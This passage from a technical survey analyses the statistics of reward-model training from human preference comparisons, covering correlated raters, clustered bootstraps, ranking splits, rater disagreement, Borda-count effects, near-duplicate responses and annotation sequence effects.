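The correction depends on how many comparisons each rater makes and how strongly they are correlated. For a single feature, consider each comparison's contribution to the slope, which is $V_i$ times the difference in that feature. Suppose that all $n$ contributions have variance $s^2$, that they come in groups of $m$, and that any two in the same group have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average then has $n$ terms from single comparisons and $n(m-1)$ from pairs within groups:

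$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[ns^2+n(m-1)\rho s^2\big]=\frac{s^2}{n}\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big).$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent contributions would have variance $s^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 200 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 10.95, so the 10,000 comparisons carry as much information as about 913 independent ones. The correct error bars are 3.3 times as wide as those that assume independence. The value 0.05 is illustrative, but fairly mild differences in taste can produce it. For example, it would arise if half the raters chose the longer response 61 percent of the time and the other half chose it 39 percent of the time, when longer and shorter responses are equally good on average.

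A developer who can afford another 10,000 comparisons should therefore look for new raters. Asking the same 50 people for 400 comparisons each instead of 200 raises the effective sample size only from 913 to 955, whereas hiring 50 more people doubles it to 1,826. More comparisons from the original 50 can never raise it above $50/0.05$, or 1,000.

The effective sample size can differ from one feature to another. If raters disagree about length but agree about whether code runs, the same dataset has 913 effective comparisons for the weight on length and nearly 10,000 for the weight on working code. Some habits do no harm, such as when some raters lean toward whichever response appears first and others toward the second. Their deviations are correlated, but a random display order makes the contributions to the slope cancel.

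Unequal workloads make matters worse. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derives a variance formula in which the relevant group size is

$$\nu=\frac1n\sum_g m_g^2,$$

where $m_g$ is the number of comparisons that rater $g$ made. This is the average group size from the point of view of a comparison, not a rater, so busy raters dominate it. If ten of the 50 raters made 800 comparisons each and the other 40 made 50 each, the average rater would still have made 200, but $\nu$ would be 650. With the same correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size would fall from 913 to 299. The formula also assumes that any two of a rater's answers are equally correlated, which is doubtful if answers from the same session resemble each other most.

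### Raters crossed with prompts

In the invented dataset, every prompt belongs to one rater, so grouping by rater is enough. In MultiPref, four people answer each query, and each shares other queries with other people. Prompts can have effects of their own. For example, a response might contain an error that the reward model's features do not capture, so that all four raters reject it more often than the fitted reward predicts. Different raters' blocks are then not independent. Merging all raters who share a prompt would not solve the problem, because chains of shared prompts could put nearly everyone in the same group.

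Owen's formula allows for both kinds of grouping. It splits each observation's variance into a part $\sigma_A^2$ from the rater, a part $\sigma_B^2$ from the prompt and a remainder $\sigma_E^2$. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac1n\big(\nu_A\sigma_A^2+\nu_B\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2\big),$$

where $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$ are the group sizes defined above, for raters and prompts. Suppose all 50 raters judge the same 200 queries, and the correlation is 0.05 both within raters and within queries. The effective sample size is then 746, while a correction for raters alone would still give 913. The discrepancy can be far larger. In a set of 100 million movie ratings from Netflix, Owen found a $\nu$ of about 646 for customers and 56,200 for movies. An analyst who grouped those ratings only by customer would leave out the larger of the two corrections.

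A bootstrap estimates error bars by repeatedly refitting a model to resampled data. The ordinary bootstrap draws single comparisons at random, which breaks up the groups and makes the estimated variance much too small. The pigeonhole bootstrap draws raters and prompts separately, each with replacement, and keeps the comparisons that pair a drawn rater with a drawn prompt. It slightly overstates the variance, and in the example with 50 raters and 200 shared queries, the error bars would be about 7 percent too wide. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no exact bootstrap exists for such data.

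Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, use random weights instead of resampling, which is easier with very large datasets. In one version, a developer would toss a coin for each rater and each prompt, then refit the reward model to the comparisons whose rater and prompt both got heads, about a quarter of the data. The spread of the results over many rounds gives the error bars. The method extends to further kinds of groups, such as the language model that wrote the responses, but it can then overstate the variance more. It can do so by a factor of up to about 3 with two kinds of groups and up to about 7 with three.

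The theory behind these methods concerns a table with a row for each rater and a column for each prompt. The rows and the columns must each be exchangeable, and entries that share neither a row nor a column must be independent. Each entry then depends only on three independent random quantities, one for its rater, one for its prompt and one for the entry itself. Davezies and his coauthors use this structure to extend the step with random signs, which fails when a proof swaps single comparisons from the same rater. Their later paper, *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch, 2019), proves that averages over such a table converge to their expected values for all functions in a class at once, under conditions much like those for i.i.d. data. Applied to a reward model's losses, this means that training loss still approaches expected loss as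 the numbers of raters and prompts both grow. The result holds in the limit and does not give an error bar for a given dataset.

The speed of convergence in the 2018 theorem depends on the number of raters or the number of prompts, whichever is smaller. With 50 raters, even a million prompts would not make the guarantee much tighter. The theorem also assumes that the average number of observations per cell of the table approaches a positive constant. In MultiPref, only about 3 percent of the cells could contain an answer. If a developer kept adding raters and prompts with only a few answers per prompt, that share would go to zero and the theorem would no longer apply. Owen's variance formulas take the pattern of filled cells as given, so they fit sparse preference data better.

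Grouping by both rater and prompt raises a problem that grouping by rater alone does not. Suppose each rater and each prompt has a random sign, plus or minus one, and every deviation is the product of the two. Any two deviations from the same rater are uncorrelated, but the average of all the deviations is the average rater sign times the average prompt sign, and this product does not follow a normal distribution. Menzel (2017), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, proves that because of such cases, no method can reliably estimate the distribution of a two-way average for all possible kinds of data. Cautious methods are still available, but they give wider intervals. Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, developed a bootstrap that first identifies which kind of limiting distribution applies and also allows dependence over time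 along one dimension. It is designed for linear regression, so a developer would have to extend it to the logistic model behind a reward model.

### Rankings split into pairs

A rater who ranks $K$ responses to one prompt provides $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so a ranking of four responses gives 6 and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues reported that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass, so it predicted new comparisons worse. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled data can adjust the model to the same text eight times.

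Ouyang and colleagues solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in one training step. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. The change also saved computation, because the model scores each of the nine responses once instead of scoring both responses in each of 36 pairs. It prevents the optimizer from returning to the same responses within a pass, but the pairs are still not independent, and a ranking of nine still contains less information than 36 separate comparisons.

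Zhu and colleagues analyze both splitting rankings into pairs and fitting whole rankings. They assume the Plackett-Luce model, in which a rater picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, then picks the next best from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Under this model, the comparison between any two responses in the ranking follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. But the pairs are dependent, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

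Theorem 4.2 shows that the split estimator, which treats all the pairs as separate comparisons, still converges. The bound has the same form as in Lemma 3.1, but $n$ is now the number of rankings, and $\Sigma$ averages over all the pairs in them. For a thousand rankings of nine responses, $n$ is therefore 1,000, although the rankings contain 36,000 pairs. The proof collects the 36 deviations from each ranking into one vector. It requires vectors from different rankings to be independent, but allows any dependence within a vector.

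One step in the published proof wrongly bounds the total squared length of all the deviations by a multiple of $d+\log(1/\delta)$, although that length grows in proportion to the number of rankings. The argument from Lemma 3.1, which uses the fact that only $d$ directions matter, repairs the step and gives the same theorem.

Theorem 4.3 compares the two estimators when the number of rankings is large. Both are approximately normal around $\theta^{\star}$, and the variance of the split estimator has the same form as the corrected variance above, with rankings as the groups. If all responses have equal rewards, this variance is $(K+1)/3$ times what it would be if the pairs were independent, where $K$ is the number of responses in each ranking. The 6 pairs from a ranking of four then give as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine give as much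 as 10.8. A developer who treated the 36 pairs as independent would report error bars that are too narrow by a factor of 1.8.

Fitting the whole ranking is more efficient because it uses the correct joint probability of the pairs. When the rewards are equal, the split estimator's variance is about 6 percent larger for rankings of four and 14 percent larger for rankings of nine. (These figures include a factor of one half that appears in the proof but is missing from the theorem's formula for whole rankings.) Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimators converged, but the whole-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for rankings of nine than of four. This advantage depends on the Plackett-Luce model being right. The split estimator only requires each pair to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so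 a developer who doubts that people rank responses as the Plackett-Luce model describes might reasonably accept the extra variance.

### Dependency graphs

A different approach gives a generalization bound for dependent comparisons without modeling their correlations. It represents each comparison as a point in a graph and joins two points if the comparisons might depend on each other. If no point has more than $\Delta$ neighbors, $\Delta+1$ colors are enough to give every pair of joined points different colors. Comparisons of the same color are independent, so ordinary bounds apply to each color and can then be combined.

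Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, use this idea to bound the expected loss of a reward model. With high probability, it exceeds the training loss by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta+1}{S}},$$

where $S$ is the number of labeled pairs. For i.i.d. comparisons, $\Delta$ is zero and the factor is the familiar $1/\sqrt S$.

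In the invented dataset, each comparison shares its rater with 199 others, so the factor is $\sqrt{200/10{,}000}$, the same as for 50 independent comparisons. The formula for effective sample size gave 913 because it used the strength of the correlation. The graph records only whether comparisons might be dependent, so its bound holds even if each rater's 200 answers are all copies of one another, but it is no tighter if they are only slightly correlated. If all 50 raters judged the same 200 queries, each comparison would have 248 neighbors, and the equivalent number would fall to 40.

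Hwang and his coauthors developed the bound for SeqRank, a method that derives extra labels from a rater's answers. Their raters compare short clips of a robot's movements, called segments, instead of text. Ordinary collection uses two new segments for every answer. In SeqRank's sequential scheme, the rater compares each new segment with the previous one. In the root scheme, the rater compares it with the best one so far. If the rater prefers A to B and B to C, SeqRank labels A as better than C without asking the rater. The table shows how many labels this yields in long rounds, and how fast the generalization bound shrinks with the number of rounds $T$.

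| Scheme | Segments needed for $N$ answers | Average number of labeled pairs per answer | Rate of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | $2N$ | 1 | $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ |
| Sequential | $N+1$ | 1.39 | $\ln T/\sqrt T$ |
| Root | $N+1$ | 2 | $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ |

These rates hold only if the number of segments per round, $M$, stays fixed. In the root scheme, the limit on $\Delta$ and the number of labeled pairs per round both grow roughly in proportion to $M$, so larger rounds do not improve the factor $\sqrt{(\Delta+1)/S}$. The constants multiplying this factor grow as fast as $M^2$, so the overall bound gets worse. The slower rate for the sequential scheme seems to be an artifact of the proof. A round with $M$ segments contains at most $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so no pair can have more neighbors than that, however many rounds there are. With $M$ fixed, this limit would give the sequential scheme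 the same rate as the others.

A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes the rater always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Real raters make mistakes, and SeqRank can multiply them. Suppose a rater has compared nine segments under the root scheme and then mistakenly prefers the tenth, which is the worst, to the current best. SeqRank then also labels the tenth as better than the other eight, so one wrong answer produces nine wrong labels. The root scheme also uses earlier answers to choose each query, which is another source of dependence.

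Hwang and colleagues tested both schemes in simulations with error-free feedback and ten random seeds per task. In five walking, running and hopping tasks, the root scheme raised the average reward by 29 percent over separate pairs, and the sequential scheme raised it by 10 percent. In six object-handling tasks, the root scheme raised the average success rate by 25 percent and the sequential scheme by 1 percent. Nearly two thirds of the root scheme's gain in reward came from a single task, in which a four-legged robot learned to walk, and results for that task varied widely between seeds. When five people each trained the simulated running robot from scratch with 200 answers, the root scheme did 48 percent better than separate pairs. This suggests that the extra labels can be useful even when people make mistakes, though five participants are too few to show how often the mistakes matter.

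### Responses that share a beginning

Comparisons can also be dependent because the responses share text. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, generate the responses to a prompt as a tree. The language model writes an opening, continues it in several ways, and then continues each of those in several ways. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete response, and raters compare pairs of these responses. The usual method, which the researchers call chain-based, generates each response independently.

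Tree-shaped data don't violate the conditions of Lemma 3.1, but they change the matrix $\Sigma$ because two responses with the same opening differ in fewer features. For a generalization bound, comparisons from one tree don't count as independent draws.

Qiu and his coauthors represent responses as points in a network to analyze how the shape of the data affects a reward model. Some links come from comparisons, and others join responses that a pretrained model already treats as similar. The uncertainty about the reward gap between two responses is the variance of the best inference along the paths that connect them. The theory measures how varied the possible responses are by dividing them into $M$ clusters of similar size and describing how the typical uncertainty within a cluster falls as $M$ grows. For varied tasks, it may fall like $M^{-\alpha}$.

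Theorem 4.5 gives upper bounds on the average uncertainty for a dataset $D$ with $|D|$ comparisons. For varied tasks with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and with substantial uncertainty remaining along the links between similar responses, the bound for tree-shaped data is lower than the chain-based one by a factor of

$$\frac{(\log|D|)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log|D|}.$$

If the uncertainty along those links becomes very small, the chain-based bound is lower instead. For less varied tasks, the two bounds are of the same order. Even in the favorable case, the advantage is modest at realistic sizes. With 20,000 comparisons, the factor is 1.4 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.55 for $\alpha=0.9$. The theorem also leaves the constants unspecified, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the actual uncertainty is lower. The theory assumes that a trained reward model behaves approximately like an ideal reasoner on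 the network, which is an analogy and not a result about neural networks.

The experiments are more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues built tree-shaped and chain-based datasets of about 20,000 comparisons each for conversation, mathematics and dialogue summarization, trained reward models on them, and used the reward models to fine-tune language models. The models from tree-shaped data won 74, 63 and 58 percent of direct contests against those from chain-based data on the three tasks. However, GPT-4 both labeled the preferences and judged the contests, so the results may not carry over to human raters. The labeling task also differed. For tree-shaped data, GPT-4 saw the common opening as context and compared only the parts that followed, which were on average about a fifth shorter than the chain-based responses. The improvement might come as much from easier comparisons as from how the responses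 depend on one another.

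## Raters who disagree, and what the fitted reward then estimates

Using the same rater repeatedly can make comparisons dependent, because that person's tastes affect many of them. If a developer instead draws queries from a fixed distribution and sends each one to a new rater, chosen at random from one population, the comparisons are i.i.d. however sharply the raters disagree. But when they disagree, there may be no single true reward for the fitted reward to approach.

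Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model each user as an independent draw from a population, with personal rewards. The user chooses between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to those rewards. A single reward fitted to everyone's choices then describes what they call a "mythical" user, who may not resemble anyone in the population.

Generalization bounds hold unchanged when raters disagree, since the choice of rater is one more source of randomness in each i.i.d. draw. Estimation bounds no longer apply, because they assume that a single set of weights $\theta^{\star}$ generates every answer.

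Im and Li's *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) gives a generalization bound for direct preference optimization (DPO) on data that mix many values. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The number of samples needed per value grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. However, the theory assumes that every prompt reveals which value is at stake, so two raters never disagree about the same query. The bound is also far from practical, because with ten values its stated confidence level is positive only if each cluster of prompts has more than about 160,000 samples.

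### Two groups and three responses

Some disagreement among raters is harmless. The pooled choices still follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly under the independent logistic biases that Sun and colleagues assume. Differences among real groups of raters may not satisfy that assumption.

Suppose response A is short and accurate, B is long and accurate, and C is long and inaccurate. Half the raters care only about brevity, and for them A's reward exceeds B's by 4 while B's and C's are equal. The other half care only about accuracy, and for them A's and B's rewards are equal while B's exceeds C's by 4. A gap of 4 gives a choice probability of 0.982, and equal rewards give 0.5. The pooled probability of preferring A to B is the average of these, 0.741, and the same holds for B over C. Both groups prefer A to C with probability 0.982.

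No Bradley-Terry reward can produce these three probabilities. A probability of 0.741 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.05, and two such gaps would put A 2.10 above C. The probability of preferring A to C would then be 0.891, not 0.982. The table shows what a developer with unlimited data would obtain from different sets of pairs. In the last row, all three pairs are equally common.

| Pairs compared | Fitted gap, A to B | Fitted gap, B to C | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted A over C |
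|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| A–B and A–C | 1.05 | 2.95 | 0.741 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| B–C and A–C | 2.95 | 1.05 | 0.950 | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| All three | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.934 |

The raters are the same in every row, yet B is much closer to A than to C in the second row and much closer to C than to A in the third. More comparisons would make these estimates more precise but would not reduce the difference between them.

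The example also shows that Lemma 3.1 no longer allows arbitrary queries, because the deviations $V_i$ no longer all have mean zero. In the last row of the table, raters choose A over B 4.8 percentage points less often than the fitted reward predicts, and A over C 4.8 points more often. These errors cancel in the slope of the likelihood only because the two pairs are equally common. If the developer asked about A and C more often, the slope would no longer be zero and the fitted reward would change.

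A developer can still put valid error bars on the estimate if the queries are also i.i.d. draws. The corrected variance from the discussion of repeated raters applies here, with each comparison as its own group. But these error bars describe how far the estimate may be from the reward that best fits that distribution of queries.

### What determines the best-fitting reward

Theorem 5.2 of Pukdee and colleagues gives a general description of this reward. For a single prompt, write $\omega_{ab}$ for the pooled probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$, and $w_{ab}$ for the share of comparisons that concern this pair. The expected loss of a reward $r$ is then

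$$\mathcal{L}(r)=C+\sum_{\{a,b\}}w_{ab}\,D\big(\omega_{ab}\,\|\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)\big),\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probability equals the pooled probability and grows as the two move apart. The constant $C$ comes from the unpredictability of the choices, and no reward can reduce it. Training therefore minimizes the average divergence between the reward's predictions and the pooled probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often raters see it. In the first row of the table, the pair A–C has weight zero, so predicting 0.891 instead of 0.982 does not increase the loss.

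A developer could easily overlook this kind of misfit. When all three pairs are equally common, $C$ is 0.411 and the best-fitting reward's expected loss is 0.425. A generalization bound would correctly predict a loss near 0.425 on new comparisons. Only 0.013 of that loss comes from fitting a single reward to both groups.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation with 16 possible responses. They altered the preference probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry reward could reproduce them, without changing the best-fitting reward. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the root-mean-square distance from the best-fitting reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The mean error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, still well above the 2.8 points reached with a true Bradley-Terry reward. The simulation confirms that the fit converges to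 the best-fitting reward, but they did not vary how often each pair appeared.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove that the fitted reward can depend on how responses are sampled. They assume that both responses in a query are drawn independently from one distribution $\pi$, such as the output of a language model. Their Proposition 2 shows that the best-fitting reward correctly predicts each response's average win rate against $\pi$, even if it mispredicts individual pairs. Theorem 2 shows that if it mispredicts any pair, another distribution over the same responses leads to different reward gaps. The proof makes one response in the mispredicted pair more common. That pair then counts for more in the other response's win rate, so the old reward no longer predicts it correctly.

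Even the fitted reward's ranking of the responses can depend on $\pi$. In an example from the same paper, three raters each have a perfectly consistent ranking of three responses, X, Y and Z. One rater ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the raters then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. If all three responses are equally common, their fitted rewards are equal. If Y is twice as common as each of the others, the win rates are 54 percent for X, 50 percent for Y and 46 percent for Z, so X gets the highest reward. If Z is more common instead, Y gets the highest reward. In practice, $\pi$ seldom stays fixed for long, because a language model changes its mix of responses during training and a developer may also change the mix by choosing queries in light of earlier answers.

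### The Borda count and hidden context

The Borda count, an old voting rule, ranks responses by their average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward-model training ranks responses the same way when every pair of responses is equally common. They assume unlimited data, a small penalty on large rewards, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Their theory covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or perhaps the day of the week.

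The Borda count does not reflect how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of customers lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but four out of five comparisons go against it, so a reward model will learn to score responses higher when they leave it out.

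The two criteria sometimes agree. Suppose each response's utility is its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. By Theorem 3.2, the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if these deviations are i.i.d. across responses and small differences between them are possible. The i.i.d. condition fails for the Pell Grant because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case in which most raters prefer the response with the higher average utility in every pair, but the fitted reward still does not rank all the responses by average utility.

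A better fitting method would not solve the problem, because the data don't contain the missing information. In the two-group example, gaps of 4 and 0 between A and B produce a pooled probability of 0.741 and an average gap of 2. Gaps of 10 and $-0.07$ also produce 0.741, but with an average gap of almost 5. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that for any method and any margin of error, there are two raters whose average reward the method misses by more than that margin, even when given every exact pooled probability. A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that no method can always recover even the order of average utilities.

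A developer can at least detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons favor the more helpful response and half favor the less harmful one. The models' input did not include which criterion applied. In one version of the method, the responses' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

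Mixing the criteria made an ordinary reward model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. It preferred the harmful response for 4 percent of these prompts when trained only on harmlessness and 25 percent when trained on the combined data. Another version of the new method, also trained on the combined data, preferred the harmful response for 32 percent when judged by average scores. Scoring each response by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution reduced this to 13 percent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This caution is useful when one criterion is harmlessness, but it could make matters worse for the Pell Grant, since a low score from most customers would count against the grant even more heavily.

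### Near-duplicate responses

The mix of responses can change without a new language model. In the example with X, Y and Z, adding a near-copy of Y has the same effect as making Y twice as common, so X moves to the top even though no rater's preferences have changed. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under standard reward-model fitting, adding a response almost identical to an existing one can change the fitted rewards substantially, even if the data record every pooled probability exactly.

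One remedy for near-duplicate responses weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison's weight is then proportional to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, if the space is a unit square and three responses lie at its corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9,1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two similar responses share the remaining 0.42. The fitted rewards therefore change little. In practice, the coordinates would come from an embedding, so the result depends on whether distances in the embedding reflect differences that raters care about.

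In a small experiment, Procaccia and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave the highest average reward to descriptions focusing on romance. When the researchers added near-duplicates to the training data, descriptions focusing on art received the highest average reward instead. The weighted method gave similar rewards with and without the near-duplicates. The experiment used one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers note that it does not show how common the problem is in real datasets.

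Pairwise comparisons also don't show which responses appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each person's utilities follow a joint normal distribution. If all the average utilities are equal, people split evenly on every pair, however the utilities are correlated. Theorem 3.2 extends this to other averages and shows that infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit any set of pairwise probabilities.

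Asking raters to pick the best of three responses solves this problem. The classic example is a choice between a blue bus and two almost identical red buses run by different companies. If half the population prefers red, the other half will choose the blue bus when all three are offered. The logit model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry for pairs, would predict that only a third choose it. In the normal model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices identify both averages and correlations, apart from shifts and rescalings that don't affect anyone's choice.

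### Raters who contradict themselves

So far, each rater's answers have reflected definite preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers do not. People often give an opinion because someone asked for one, or form it on the spot from details of the wording. If the resulting errors were random and equally likely in either direction, they would mostly shrink the fitted reward gaps, and the order of win rates would stay the same. For example, if raters tossed a coin for a fifth of their answers, a choice probability of 0.982 would fall to 0.886, and the corresponding reward gap would fall from 4 to 2.05.

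To check whether inconsistency behaves like this, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited online each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. The participants rated single prompts, not pairs of responses, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about reward models.

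Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by type of harm. They measured each rater's inconsistency by dividing the variance of the rater's ratings within a group by the variance in random sets of that rater's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and mean rating was $-0.65$. Random errors around a shared opinion would not produce such a difference, so removing inconsistent raters changes the opinion that the data represent as well as reducing noise.

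The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict, harmful or harmless, for 18.6 percent of prompts. Its appendix describes the simulation, which repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and used a rating of 50 as the threshold. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent) when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. These counts add up to 18.7 percent of prompts, so the reported figure seems to combine them, and the effect of filtering alone is probably closer to 11 percent. Either figure would likely be lower for a dataset with fewer borderline prompts.

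The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from mild to severe, so a rater who carefully distinguishes mild from severe requests about the same type of harm will have a high variance within that group. Repeated questions give more direct evidence of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of prompts to have the same meaning, and 17 percent of raters' paired scores on them differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Such differences are hard to explain as careful distinctions, though three pairs are too few to show how common they are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

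### The population average as a target

A developer arguably does not need a shared true reward. A chatbot with millions of users cannot satisfy everyone, so it is reasonable to aim for what people prefer on average. Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as a minimal requirement for a system that serves people with different preferences. However, comparisons measure average choices, which are not the same as average utility.

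Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this difference can cost. Utilities in their theory lie between 0 and 1, and a number $\beta$ sets how strongly they influence choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, for the least favorable population. With one comparison per user, no method can have a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

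even with unlimited users. For $\beta=5$ this is 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best achievable average utility. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. The distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$ if the trained model has to stay close to the original one, as it usually does in practice. If the sampling of the two responses in a query is also correlated, no bound in terms of $\beta$ holds at all. These are worst cases, and real populations may lose much less.

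For a developer who is content with average choices, a preference model is a better option than a single reward. Munos and colleagues train one that takes both responses as input and predicts the share of people who would prefer each. With enough data on all three pairs in the two-group example, it would learn shares of 0.741, 0.741 and 0.982, regardless of how often each pair appeared. They then look for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. Gölz and colleagues show that this approach has a distortion of about $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$, the lowest possible, even when the trained model has to stay close to the original. The preference model still describes whichever raters supplied the data.

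To estimate the population average, a developer therefore needs each wave of raters to be a random sample of the intended population, which a vendor's workforce or a product's current customers may not be. The choice of rater must also be unrelated to the query. Suppose a vendor sends the comparison of A and B only to raters who care about accuracy, and the comparison of B and C only to raters who care about length. Both comparisons then split evenly, and the fitted reward rates all three responses equally, although 98 percent of choices between A and C would favor A. A developer may have good reasons to send medical questions to doctors and everyday questions to crowdworkers, but the resulting reward does not represent the average of any one population.

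Weighting can correct a sample with the wrong proportions. If low-income students make up 40 percent of the target population but only 20 percent of the raters, the developer can give their comparisons a weight of 2 and everyone else's a weight of 0.75. For independent comparisons of equal variance, this reduces the effective sample size by a fifth. Even then, 60 percent of the weighted choices would go against the Pell Grant. The developer can also weight only by traits it has recorded. In Li and colleagues' data, education, gender, politics and experience of online abuse all predicted harm ratings, but the demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2 percent of the variance, or 7 percent with interactions between traits. Much of the variance came from the prompts, so these figures understate how much traits matter to disagreement. Still, they give little reason to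 think that matching a few demographic proportions would make a convenience sample representative.

The best way for a developer to estimate average utility is to collect many answers from each person. Gölz and colleagues point out that enough Bradley-Terry choices by one user would reveal that user's reward gaps, which the developer could then average across users. To do this, the developer must record who made each comparison and fit rewards for individuals. Each person's choices must also be random in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, since someone who always picks the better response never reveals how much better it is.

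## Comparisons collected at different times

Collecting comparisons at different times can undermine a guarantee in two ways. First, earlier comparisons can affect a rater's later answers. A tired rater may read less carefully, and an excellent response may make the next one look worse. These sequence effects make comparisons dependent, but they fade, and the distribution of answers stays the same over many sessions. Second, the reward can drift, as when raters who used to like long responses come to prefer short ones. Collecting more comparisons reduces the error from sequence effects but not from drift.

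### Sequence effects among annotators

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for these effects in several datasets labeled by crowdworkers. They predicted each label from the same worker's previous label, with expert labels as a control. If workers judged each item on its own, the previous label would add nothing to the prediction.

In two tasks with binary labels, workers were less likely to give a label if they had just given it to the previous item. For workers who agreed with the experts at least 60 percent of the time, the estimates imply that if the chance of giving a label is 50 percent after the opposite label, it is 46 percent after the same label when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 36 percent when judging which of two events came first. Workers may expect labels to alternate, like gamblers who expect heads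 after a run of tails, or they may judge each item by contrast with the last.

Scores for machine translations showed the opposite pattern, with a high score making the next one slightly higher. The coefficient on the previous score was 0.03 for workers who passed all quality checks and 0.19 for those who failed them. For the better workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still calibrating their scale at the start. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced this difference to 0.12, because they all saw the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the effect becomes independent noise instead of a shared bias.

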